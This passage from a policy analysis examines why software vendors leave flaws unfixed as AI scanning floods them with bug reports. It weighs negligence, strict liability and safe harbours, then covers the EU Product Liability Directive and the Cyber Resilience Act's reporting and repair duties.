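In the first row, $200,000 of work would prevent $1 million of expected losses, but the vendor would save only $100,000, so it does nothing. AI then triples the chance of an attack, and the vendor acts out of self-interest, without any new law. In the last row, many vendors need the same scarce engineers, and the price of a fix doubles. The vendor again does nothing, although its users face three times the original expected loss.

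The vendor makes a $200,000 fix only if *p* is above 10 percent. If it bore the whole loss, it would make the fix whenever *p* was above 1 percent. Doubling the cost of the fix raises these thresholds to 20 percent and 2 percent, but the first is still ten times the second because the ratio is always 1 divided by *s*. AI can make a particular flaw worth fixing for the vendor by changing *p* or *C*, but it can't close the gap between what is worth fixing for the vendor and what is worth fixing for everyone unless it also changes *s*.

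This calculation also depends on how many customers install the patch. If only 60 percent do, the fix in the second row saves the vendor $180,000 instead of $300,000 and no longer pays for itself. Customers who don't patch therefore weaken the vendor's incentive to write patches, even for customers who would have installed them.

### The assumptions behind each view

The two camps could accept the same rule and disagree about what to put into it:

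| Term | The market copes if | The market falls short if |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Investors and customers punish slow vendors | Most losses stay with users |
| *p* | Attacks become likely enough to worry vendors | Each flaw still looks unlikely to be the one attackers use |
| *C* | AI makes the whole repair cheaper | Checking, testing and release stay expensive |

The evidence on *p* weakens the optimistic case. VulnCheck found that attackers have used about 1.4 percent of this year's CVEs, which gives a rough average for *p*. At that rate, the invented vendor would expect to lose $28,000 and would not spend $200,000 on a fix, even though its users would expect to lose $280,000. The chance that attackers will use an unfixed flaw may be higher, because the average includes many flaws that vendors and operators fixed quickly. It also varies widely between flaws.

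AI hasn't yet made attacks noticeably faster either. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. They add that they can't tell from the records whether defenders have kept up with the extra flaws or attackers haven't yet used AI on a large scale.

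Attackers can also get in without exploiting a software flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Verizon's 2025 figures, which show that 20 percent of breaches started with exploited vulnerabilities and 22 percent with stolen or abused login details. If buying a password is cheaper than exploiting a new flaw, a criminal may not bother with the flaw, however easily AI could find it. This supports Jim Williamson's view that AI won't help criminals much, but it also weakens the argument that fear of attacks will make vendors fix more. If *p* stays low, customers suffer fewer attacks and vendors have little reason to clear the backlog. If *p* rises sharply, vendors will fix more, but perhaps only after many customers have been harmed.

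The chance of attack may also change while a flaw remains unfixed. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the attackers targeting each flaw as a population that can grow until the flaw is patched, although in one version their interest fades. If the population grows, a vendor that estimated *p* only once, when the report arrived, could badly underestimate the cost of waiting.

Optimists have a better case on at least some parts of *C*. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of dealing with flaws into finding candidates, checking them, assessing how much harm they could do, preparing a fix, and getting it reviewed and shipped. AI has made finding candidates cheap. Anthropic said that one campaign of a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833.

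Checking can cost more than that. When an earlier Anthropic model sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox, Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, so each accepted flaw costs $255 to $2,545 to check. Accuracy has since improved. At the 90.6 percent rate that independent firms found for Mythos Preview, the same assumptions give about $55 to $552.

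Reports that are easier to act on may reduce the cost further. Lbath and colleagues found that programmes that sent outside maintainers a carefully chosen set of reports had 58 to 94 percent of them fixed, against 5 to 26 percent for programmes that sent reports in bulk. Bulk reports from an automated Linux testing system already had a low fix rate between 2019 and 2023, when 26 percent were fixed within 90 days. The selective and bulk programmes also differed in their targets and in how serious and valid their reports were, so the method of reporting can't explain the whole difference.

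Sistany thinks the later stages will keep *C* high even as AI gets better at writing patches. Engineers still have to work out what a patch might break, adapt it to the older versions that customers use, and schedule a release. He admits he knows of no published breakdown of these costs, and says he would be wrong if writing the patch turned out to be the main expense.

None of this evidence measures *s*. The share price falls that Telang and Wattal found suggest it was above zero for well-known vendors before 2007, but they couldn't say how the vendors' losses compared with their customers'. For an unpaid maintainer, *s* may be close to zero, and the rule then predicts that nothing gets fixed. The rule leaves out pride and a sense of duty, which lead many volunteers to fix flaws anyway.

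### Which flaws remain

Sistany, an independent researcher in Ottawa, argued in September 2026 that the flaws vendors leave unfixed are worse than a random selection.

He starts with a measure that he calls release coverage, meaning the share of identified vulnerabilities that a vendor has fixed by the time a product ships:

*release coverage = vulnerabilities fixed before release ÷ vulnerabilities identified before release*

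A vulnerability counts as identified once someone has confirmed it, removed duplicates and tied it to that release. It counts as fixed only if it is gone from the product, so a workaround that makes it harder to exploit doesn't qualify. If a vendor confirms 100 flaws, fixes 60 and finds workarounds for another 15, its release coverage is 60 percent and the release ships with a "residue" of 40 flaws. Since a vendor could raise the percentage by searching less, Sistany wants it to publish what it scanned and how.

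No vendor publishes its release coverage. The closest data are for operators, who fully fixed 26 percent of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. Sistany warns that installing a patch is a different decision from writing one, so we can't infer vendors' release coverage from these numbers.

He argues that vendors weigh the cost of a repair against the flaw's estimated severity and make the cheap repairs first, which leaves the expensive ones. Repairs are expensive when they involve the basic design, span several components, or touch something the rest of the product relies on. Flaws that need such repairs also tend to be valuable to attackers. An outdated library in code that nobody can reach is easy to replace and useless to an intruder. But if two services trust each other when they shouldn't, fixing the mistake may mean redesigning both, and an attacker can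 exploit everything built on that trust.

Sistany gives a counterexample himself. A parser is the part of a program that interprets incoming data, such as an image or a web page. A memory error in a parser that accepts data from strangers is usually cheap to fix, yet attackers will pay a lot for it because it is easy to reach. He therefore makes only the weaker claim that the residue leans towards design errors.

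The decision rule shows how this could happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the invented vendor finds nine minor flaws in addition to the design error from the table. Each minor flaw costs $1,000 to fix and exposes users to an expected loss of $20,000, of which the vendor bears $2,000. The vendor fixes all nine but leaves the design error, which would cost $200,000 to fix and exposes users to an expected loss of $1 million. Its release coverage is 90 percent, but it has removed only about 15 percent of the expected loss. If the vendor bore more than 20 percent of the loss, it would fix the design error too. The bias therefore depends partly on *s*, and a high coverage figure may hide it.

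Some evidence suggests that easier bugs get fixed first. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) examined bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source programs with generated inputs. Among the bugs that developers fixed, intermittent ones took a median of 43 days, against 5.1 days for the rest, and the vast majority of intermittent bugs remained unfixed. Developers fixed memory leaks and divisions by zero quickly, possibly because they were easier to repair. The study also cites earlier work in which developers fixed severe bugs almost twice as fast, and Arora and colleagues likewise found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner. The order in which bugs are fixed therefore depends on severity as well as cost, as Sistany says, and some expensive bugs may get fixed because they are severe.

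But an intermittent bug isn't necessarily a design error. Separate support for the claim that design errors in particular take a lot of work to fix comes from *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt and Its Impact on Time-to-Fix* (2026), a study of design shortcuts that developers have to undo later. It notes that undoing a shortcut often means reworking several components and coordinating the people responsible for them. AI may not help much with this yet, since Lbath and colleagues found no evaluation of AI agents that work out and enforce security boundaries across more than one component.

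The weakest part of this case is the link between how expensive a flaw is to repair and how valuable it is to attackers. Pesoli and colleagues explain that the highest prices go to exploits that work remotely, reliably and without being noticed. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day. An exploit can have all three qualities even if the flaw it uses is easy to fix. Pesoli and colleagues also argue that it is harder to equip AI systems to find mistakes about who should be allowed to do what, because such mistakes depend on what the program is for and often have no recognisable pattern in the code. A vendor's scans may therefore miss many design errors and leave them off its list of known flaws. Attackers who use similar tools may miss them as well.

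Vendors probably make cheap repairs first, and design errors probably accumulate among the flaws that are expensive to fix, but nobody has shown that the leftover flaws are more dangerous on average. To test that, a researcher would need lists of the flaws that vendors fixed and left unfixed at each release, and a record of which flaws attackers later used. Outsiders rarely see such lists, and Sistany argues that regulators can't act on what a vendor knows without an independent record of it.

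Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, whose models find many bugs, argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that repairing them individually won't be enough. Sistany points out that the formal proofs Chlipala favours may not catch design errors, because the specification can contain the same mistake.

A design error also gets harder to fix after release, since the vendor must then repair older versions and persuade customers to upgrade. *C* in the rule therefore rises each time the vendor delays the repair. A repair that wasn't worthwhile before the first release may look even less so before the second, unless the risk of attack has grown faster than the cost.

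## The case for making software vendors pay for harm

Liability makes a vendor compensate the people its flaws harm. In the decision rule above, this raises *s*, the share of the expected loss that the vendor bears. The danger of the flaw and the cost of repairing it stay the same, but leaving it unfixed costs the vendor more.

The law can change what a vendor does without making it bear the whole loss. In the worked example, the vendor bore 10 percent of the expected loss and didn't fix the flaw, but it would have done so if it had borne just over 20 percent. Flaws that attackers are less likely to use need a stronger rule. At VulnCheck's average chance of attack, 1.4 percent, the vendor would have to bear more than 71 percent of the loss before the fix paid for itself. A weak liability rule would therefore mainly prompt vendors to fix the flaws that attackers are most likely to use.

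Liability also eases the lemons problem. A careless vendor that expects to pay more claims has to charge more or earn less, even if buyers can't tell its code from a careful rival's.

### Strict liability, negligence and safe harbours

Under strict liability, a vendor pays whenever a defect in its product causes harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A safe harbour protects a vendor from liability if it met a stated standard of care, such as a list of development practices.

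Suppose two flaws each expose users to an expected loss of $1 million, and the vendor bears 10 percent of any loss through lost business even if nobody sues. If every victim can sue and the courts know all the costs, a vendor that cares only about money behaves like this:

| Rule | Flaw that costs $200,000 to fix | Flaw that costs $2 million to fix |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Leaves it and bears $100,000 | Leaves it and bears $100,000 |
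| Strict liability | Fixes it | Leaves it and bears $1 million |
| Negligence | Fixes it | Leaves it and bears $100,000 |
| Negligence with a safe harbour | Fixes it if the standard requires the fix | Leaves it and bears $100,000 |

Strict liability and negligence produce the same repairs here, but they differ in who pays for the harm from a flaw that is too expensive to fix. Strict liability leaves that loss with the vendor, which then has an incentive to look for a cheaper repair or drop the feature that contains the flaw. Negligence leaves most of the loss with users, which gives them more reason to keep backups and install patches.

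Courts also have more work to do under a negligence rule, because a judge has to decide what the repair would have cost. With a safe harbour, courts avoid much of this work and vendors know in advance what they must do, but once a vendor has met the standard, it has no legal reason to do more.

American reformers mostly reject strict liability for software. In *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*, Pell and Dempsey (2024) say there is general agreement that software makers should not have to insure their customers against every flaw. Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, points out that the law doesn't require cars or lawnmowers to be perfectly safe either. The difficulty is deciding how much security the law should require.

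### Is it negligent not to scan?

Judge Learned Hand gave American law its best-known formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. Hand reasoned that an owner owes a precaution when

*B < P × L*

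*B* is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident, and *L* is the loss it would cause. If a precaution only makes the accident less likely, *P* is the reduction in probability. Hand's rule is the vendor's decision rule with *s* set to 1, because Hand counted everybody's losses.

AI scanning passes the test easily. Anthropic's thousand-run campaign cost under $20,000. Having experts check 48 findings would add $24,000, at the highest rate and longest time that Pesoli and colleagues assumed. In the worked example, a successful attack costs users $20 million in total, so a $44,000 scan is worth its price if the resulting repairs cut the chance of such an attack by about 0.2 percentage points, plus enough to cover the cost of the repairs. Some flaws are cheap to fix, so a vendor with many customers would struggle to argue that looking for them was a waste of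 money.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand had rejected the kind of defence the vendor might offer, that few of its competitors scan either. Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but sets were cheap and reliable. Hand held that custom could not excuse the owners, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

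How far this applies depends on what counts as "available". In May 2026 only about fifty organisations had access to Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, so a court could hardly blame a small vendor for not using it, although weaker models could already find some of the same flaws. Since August anyone has been able to download GLM 5.3, so a vendor that ships a widely used product in December without any AI scan has a much weaker excuse.

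*The T.J. Hooper* is less helpful for judging a vendor's failure to fix known flaws. A tug captain who heard the forecast could easily have sheltered in port, but a vendor that learns of 400 flaws has no single precaution that easy, and a court would have to apply Hand's formula to each flaw separately. At a 1.4 percent chance of attack, the formula justifies the hypothetical vendor's $200,000 fix, because it costs less than the $280,000 of expected harm it would prevent. If a shortage of engineers doubled the price to $400,000, the formula would no longer justify the fix. The court would also have to estimate the chance of attack on that particular flaw, which nobody knows.

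Even a vendor that could afford each repair may lack the staff to do them all at once. If it fixes the most dangerous flaws first and attackers exploit a less dangerous one still waiting for repair, the vendor may have acted reasonably. But it may still owe customers cheaper precautions in the meantime, such as a workaround or a warning to switch off the affected feature.

### Dempsey's three classes of flaw

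Vendors can't easily predict from Hand's formula what a court will decide. Dempsey notes that case-by-case litigation over car safety went on for decades before the federal government set standards, and that a jury usually announces only whether the product was unreasonably dangerous and how much the defendant owes. Other engineers can't learn much from such a verdict.

Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), therefore proposes a federal law that would treat flaws differently based on how easily the vendor could have avoided them. Schneier, in *On Software Liabilities*, summarises the classes as easy flaws the vendor should have found and fixed, hard ones nobody could reasonably expect it to find, and those in between.

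For the easy flaws, Dempsey would list perhaps a few dozen forbidden features and mistakes, possibly as many as a hundred. The list would include default passwords, buffer overflows (in which input is written past the end of the memory set aside for it) and path traversal (which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use). A vendor whose product contained one of these would be almost automatically liable for any resulting harm.

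For the middle class of flaws, a court would ask whether the vendor had rejected a reasonable, safer design that would not have cost much more. For the hard flaws, a safe harbour would protect vendors that had followed sound development practices.

A good deal of evidence supports the list of easy flaws. Dempsey (2025), in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, reports that 21 of the 25 weaknesses on a standard list of the most dangerous software weaknesses in 2024 were also on the 2023 list, and that 15 appeared every year from 2019 to 2023. Engineers know how to eliminate several of these types of weakness. Google wrote 1.5 million lines of its Android 13 phone software in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and found no memory-safety flaws in that code. But researchers at Google and Apple concluded that rewriting their vast amount of older code this way was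 impractical, so liability for choosing an unsafe language makes more sense for new products.

In a comment on Schneier's post, Robert Thau objects that understanding a type of defect doesn't mean being able to detect every example of it. That is a fair criticism of any rule that relies only on programmers being careful. The objection is weaker when a vendor can rule out the whole type by design, and AI scanning weakens it further by making the remaining examples easier to find.

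AI further complicates the safe harbour. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had survived 27 years of expert attention, so in March 2026 it was clearly hard to find. By the end of the year, a vendor might be expected to find a similar flaw with a rented model. A safe harbour based on the practices of 2024 would protect vendors that never scan their code, so somebody would have to keep updating it.

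Dempsey himself explains how vendors could exploit a standard based on process. Under existing frameworks, a developer identifies its own risks, addresses them and documents the work, so a developer that underestimates the risks can justify weak protections. His safe harbour is also based on processes, so its value would depend on how precisely the standard described them.

The middle class could help with the expensive design errors that Sistany expects vendors to leave behind. Suppose two services trust each other without checking, and separating them after release would cost $2 million. A court that applied Hand's formula to the repair might excuse the vendor. But requiring the services to identify themselves to each other might have cost $50,000 during the original design. A court that considered the original design choice would find the vendor liable, and the vendor would probably include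 the check in its next product.

### Making vendors pay for patching instead

A vendor could also pay part of its customers' patching costs, whether or not an attack happens. In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (2011), August and Tunca used a mathematical model to compare this policy, called patch liability, with loss liability and a security standard. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates customers for damage from attacks. Under a security standard, the government sets a minimum level of security for the product. The best policy in the model depends on conditions such as how much patching costs and how often attackers strike before a patch exists.

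Patch liability encourages customers to protect themselves and, indirectly, one another. It also gives the vendor a reason to ship fewer flaws and make patches easier to install. It doesn't help customers during a zero-day attack, because there is no patch to install. Loss liability covers zero-day attacks, but customers who expect compensation have less reason to patch. A standard avoids both problems if the government can choose the right level and check that vendors meet it, which is hard when the tools for finding flaws change every few months.

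The flood of 2026 strengthens the case for patch liability in one respect. A vendor that releases 600 fixes in a month imposes a cost on customers such as Bank of America, which has 1,000 patching contractors, even if no attacker uses any of the flaws. Compensation for attacks wouldn't cover that cost. But if vendors had to pay customers for patching, every release would cost them more, and they might choose to leave minor flaws unfixed.

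### What American law allows now

An American business that loses money because of a software flaw usually has to start with its contract, which the vendor wrote. Software licences typically disclaim any promise that the product is secure and any responsibility for losses. The law adds some implied promises to sales, including that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but Pell and Dempsey explain that sellers can generally disclaim these with words such as "as is". Some consumer laws restrict such disclaimers, notably in Massachusetts. The implied promises may not cover software, however, because vendors usually license it rather than sell it and courts have long disagreed about whether it counts as goods.

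The economic loss rule generally stops a business from suing in negligence to recover purely financial losses that its contract already governs. This is sensible when two companies have negotiated a price and divided the risks, because they shouldn't be able to reopen the deal in court. The rule makes less sense when a customer had no real chance to negotiate.

The litigation between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike shows how these obstacles work. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike relied on clauses in the companies' 2022 contract that limited liability and excluded indirect losses. No attack was involved, but a customer harmed through a vulnerability would face similar terms.

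In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, applied the economic loss rule against Delta. She reasoned that two sophisticated companies could have contracted out of the rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. But she let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower fraud claim.

The gross negligence claim comes close to Hand's test. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) quotes the judge's summary of Delta's argument that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. It is hard to think of a cheaper precaution. Yet CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that Georgia law would limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2 percent of the $500 million at stake. If he is right, even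 a vendor that loses in court pays for very little of its customer's loss.

The customers of a vendor's customers are often in an even weaker position. In 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program from Progress Software, and stole data on tens of millions of people. Dark Reading's *Software Security* later reported that Progress had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses, though it faced a class action and planned to claim the full $15 million from its cyber insurance.

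In its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration called for a law that would make vendors liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and would stop them from disclaiming that liability by contract. Congress has not passed such a law. Dempsey wrote in February 2025 that one would normally assume the idea was dead under President Trump, but argued that the government could start with smaller steps, including making vendors liable for common weaknesses in software it buys.

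### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen strict liability, but for a different group of victims. The Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A vendor can owe compensation even if it wasn't careless, and it can't use a licence to exclude or cap its liability to the person harmed. If the vendor is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

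Only natural persons have the right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim and a representative can sue for a group. A hospital or an airline can't claim for its own losses. The directive also limits which losses count:

| Result of an attack through a defective product | Can the victim claim under the PLD? |
|---|---|
| A hacked medical device injures a patient | Yes |
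| Malware destroys a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, including recovery costs |
| Malware destroys files that a freelancer uses for work | No |
| A hospital loses income while its computers are down | No |
| A patient's records leak, with no other damage | No, though data protection law may give a claim |

The directive therefore raises *s* much more for a maker of insulin pumps or home routers than for a maker of accounting software. It protects patients and families, whom Dempsey's proposal does little to help, but does almost nothing for the business customers he mainly has in mind.

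Under strict liability, a claimant must still show that the product was defective, so the vendor doesn't pay for every flaw. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A vulnerability can make software defective in this sense, but releasing a patch doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

A vendor can also be liable for failing to supply a security update. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect arose after the product reached the market. The EU directive removes that defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and the vendor still controls the product, which includes being able to send it updates. The vendor must then pay if the missing updates cause a covered loss, but the directive creates no separate duty to provide them. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA),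 the EU's law on product security, does impose duties before anyone suffers harm.

#### Old knowledge and new tools

A vendor has a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The European Parliament and Council set the standard as the most advanced objective knowledge that was accessible, not the vendor's own knowledge, so a vendor that never looked for a flaw can't use its ignorance as a defence.

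AI scanning may narrow this defence considerably. If a model that anyone can download finds a flaw in an afternoon, the vendor will struggle to show that the flaw was undiscoverable. A flaw that only a restricted model could find may be harder for a court to judge. The court would have to decide whether knowledge was "accessible" when an AI developer let only about fifty organisations use the model.

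The defence refers both to the time when the product reached the market and to the period when it remained under the vendor's control. A vendor would prefer that courts use the release date, before better scanners appeared. A victim would argue that the vendor could have rescanned the product years later and sent an update. If courts accept the victim's argument, each improvement in AI scanning will expose vendors to more claims over products they have already sold.

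Countries can also keep existing exceptions to the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products. A vendor could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable flaw.

#### Who is exempt

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes code in a public repository doesn't become liable when someone else uses it. If a company puts that code in a product it sells, it is liable for the code's defects. This gives commercial users of curl, for example, a reason to help fix it. But a home user who downloads a volunteer project directly may have nobody to sue.

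Free software isn't always exempt from liability, because a business that gives it away may still be acting commercially. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small Austrian businesses, considers a free tool on a company's website and concludes that the commercial connection probably matters more than the lack of a charge.

#### When and where the rules apply

The new rules cover only products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A router that a manufacturer first sells next year falls under the new rules even if its code is twenty years old, but millions of identical routers already in people's homes do not. An update that substantially changes an old product can bring it under the new rules, but an ordinary security patch is unlikely to do so. The new directive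 will therefore have little effect at first on the installed software in which AI is finding so many flaws.

Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and seven, including France and Austria, had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

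Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026) tells German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that they will be able to claim for lost data and for harm from defective apps. In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The delays matter to victims because they generally can't use an EU directive to sue a private party until national law gives it effect. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but that won't always be enough.

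### Proving what caused the harm

Someone whose computer was attacked may have trouble showing which flaw let the attacker in, or whether a flaw was involved at all. About as many breaches start with stolen login details as with software flaws, so a vendor can suggest that the victim reused a password.

The PLD reduces this problem but does not remove it. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If the defect is of a kind that typically causes such damage, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product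 was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules help most when the vendor has the missing evidence. But after an attack on a hospital, the best record of how the intruder got in may be in the hospital's logs. The directive's disclosure rules cover the parties to the case, while national law governs access to evidence held by anyone else. An injured patient may therefore get the vendor's test results and still be unable to prove that attackers used the flaw.

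American claimants usually have fewer presumptions to rely on, but with Dempsey's list of forbidden features, a court wouldn't need experts to debate whether a feature such as a default password was reasonable. The claimant would still have to show that the attacker used it.

### Vendors that can't pay

Liability gives a weak incentive to a company with little to lose. In the worked example, a successful attack costs customers $20 million, but a vendor with $1 million in assets can't lose more than $1 million. With a 5 percent chance of attack, its expected liability is at most $50,000, so it still won't spend $200,000 on the repair. The repair is worthwhile only if the vendor has more than $4 million to lose. Owners who would hate to see their company fail may be more careful than this calculation suggests, but they may not have the money for the repair.

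The directive partly addresses this problem by giving victims someone else to sue. If a small vendor's component makes a larger company's product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either. Normally the larger company could then try to recover what it paid from the vendor, but a small software firm may negotiate a contract in which the larger company gives up that right, as long as the victim's claim stays intact.

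That arrangement puts pressure on the company best able to pay, which will probably check its suppliers' code more carefully. The company might also drop small suppliers that can't prove their products are safe, and the arrangement doesn't help customers who buy directly from a small vendor. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but these pay only after the vendor has failed, so they give it no reason to fix flaws in its software. Compulsory insurance could give vendors a reason if insurers checked their security and charged careless vendors more.

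### Operators that didn't patch

Vendors object that they shouldn't pay for an attack that a customer could have prevented by installing an update. Schneier agrees that blame belongs to several parties, including the attacker and the network's owner, but complains that the owner has been bearing all of the cost. He argues that courts already divide responsibility for car accidents among drivers, manufacturers and road builders, so they can do the same for software.

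The PLD reduces or removes a vendor's liability when the injured person negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the victim. If it did, vendors would almost never have to pay for a security flaw, because almost every loss from such a flaw involves a criminal.

The case is harder when a hospital ignores a patch and an attack then injures a patient. The patient did nothing wrong, and the hospital counts as a third party, whose failures don't normally reduce the vendor's liability to the patient. The vendor will argue that it couldn't control whether the patch was installed, which under the directive is a defence to a claim about missing updates. The patient can reply that the flaw was in the product from the start. The directive doesn't clearly settle which argument wins. If the patient's does, the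 vendor would have to pay and could then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

Holding the vendor liable even after it has released a patch would encourage it to make updates automatic and reliable, and to find flaws before release. But if the vendor can recover nothing from a hospital that failed to install the patch, the hospital has less reason to patch. Excusing the vendor on the day it released a patch would instead weaken the vendor's incentives, since it could ship flawed software, discover the flaws late, and leave overworked operators to deal with a stream of hurried fixes. How long an operator could reasonably take would depend on the patch. Two days might be too long for an automatic browser update but far too short for a patch to a hospital ventilator.

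## The case for legal duties to fix, and the problem of compliance spending

A court can order compensation only after an attack has harmed someone, but a legal duty to fix flaws applies before any attack. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell worked out when rules set in advance do better than lawsuits. Rules work better when the people who cause harm couldn't pay for all of it or have a good chance of escaping a lawsuit. Lawsuits are better when private parties know more than the authorities about the risks and how to reduce them. The cost of running each system also matters, because courts deal only with accidents that have happened, while a regulator has to supervise everybody.

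Many software vendors are too small to cover the damage from a serious attack, and many victims can't sue, because a contract stops them or because they can't show how the intruder got in. These two problems compound each other. The vendor in the earlier example has a flaw that costs $200,000 to fix and a 5 percent chance of an attack that would cost customers $20 million. Suppose it has $5 million in assets. Ignoring lost business, its expected liability is $250,000 if victims always sue and win, so it fixes the flaw. If they win only half the time, its expected liability falls to $125,000, so it doesn't fix it.

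Vendors understand their own code far better than officials do, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits rather than regulation for most flaws. No regulator could work out the right repair budget for each of the tens of thousands of flaws that appear in a year. But an authority can know more than a vendor or operator about which flaws attackers are using, because it hears from many victims, while a single hospital, for example, sees only the attacks on itself. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports deadlines for fixing exploited flaws more strongly than an order to fix everything.

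*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack information, while liability gives weak incentives to firms that may not be sued or can't pay.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU is using both. The PLD gives injured people a claim after the harm, and the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) (CRA) sets security duties for hardware and software sold in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems. The CRA excludes medical devices, cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules. Vendors based outside the EU must comply if they sell there.

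#### Reporting exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, vendors have had to report any flaw in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the vendor learns of the exploitation |
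| Notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after the vendor learns of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available |

Vendors must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the 72-hour notification covers the type of flaw, its severity and any measures the vendor has taken. Vendors file through a single online platform, which passes each report to ENISA and to the national response teams in the countries where the product is on sale. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live in mid-September.

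None of these deadlines applies to the patch itself. The 14-day period starts only once a remedy exists, so a vendor that takes a year to write a patch can still file every report on time. The reporting duty also covers only flaws that attackers use, which VulnCheck estimates are about 1.4 percent of published flaws.

Early reports can still help operators. A response team that learns of an attack before a patch exists can tell hospitals to disconnect the affected product. But a description of an unpatched flaw would also help other attackers, so the team that first receives a report may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances. Vendors have used the platform for less than three months, too short a time to tell whether reporting leads to faster patches.

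*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an early analysis of the act, compares its notion of an "actively exploited" flaw with the "known exploited" flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. The two cover much the same flaws but serve different purposes. CISA publishes its list to show operators what to fix, and generally includes a flaw only when they can do something about it. EU vendors must report actively exploited flaws to the authorities even when they have no remedy to offer.

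#### Duties to fix

The main duties still start on 11 December 2027. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) gives December 2027 as the date when security becomes a condition of selling digital products in Europe.

From then on, vendors must sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions, so a bug in code that nobody can reach may not count. Vendors must also test their products regularly, keep a list of the components in them, and fix flaws "without delay" in relation to the risk. The act does not specify how many days vendors have to fix a flaw.

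Security updates must normally be free, and vendors must release them separately from new features where that is technically possible. Separate releases should help operators, who have less to test when a patch contains only a repair. Vendors must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after release or until the support period ends, whichever is later.

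Like the PLD, the act will do little at first for software already in use. Its duties to fix don't cover products that reached the market before 11 December 2027, unless the vendor later changes them substantially. The reporting duty covers these older products too, so a vendor may have to tell the authorities that criminals are attacking an old router but have no duty under the act to repair it.

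#### How fines change the vendor's decision

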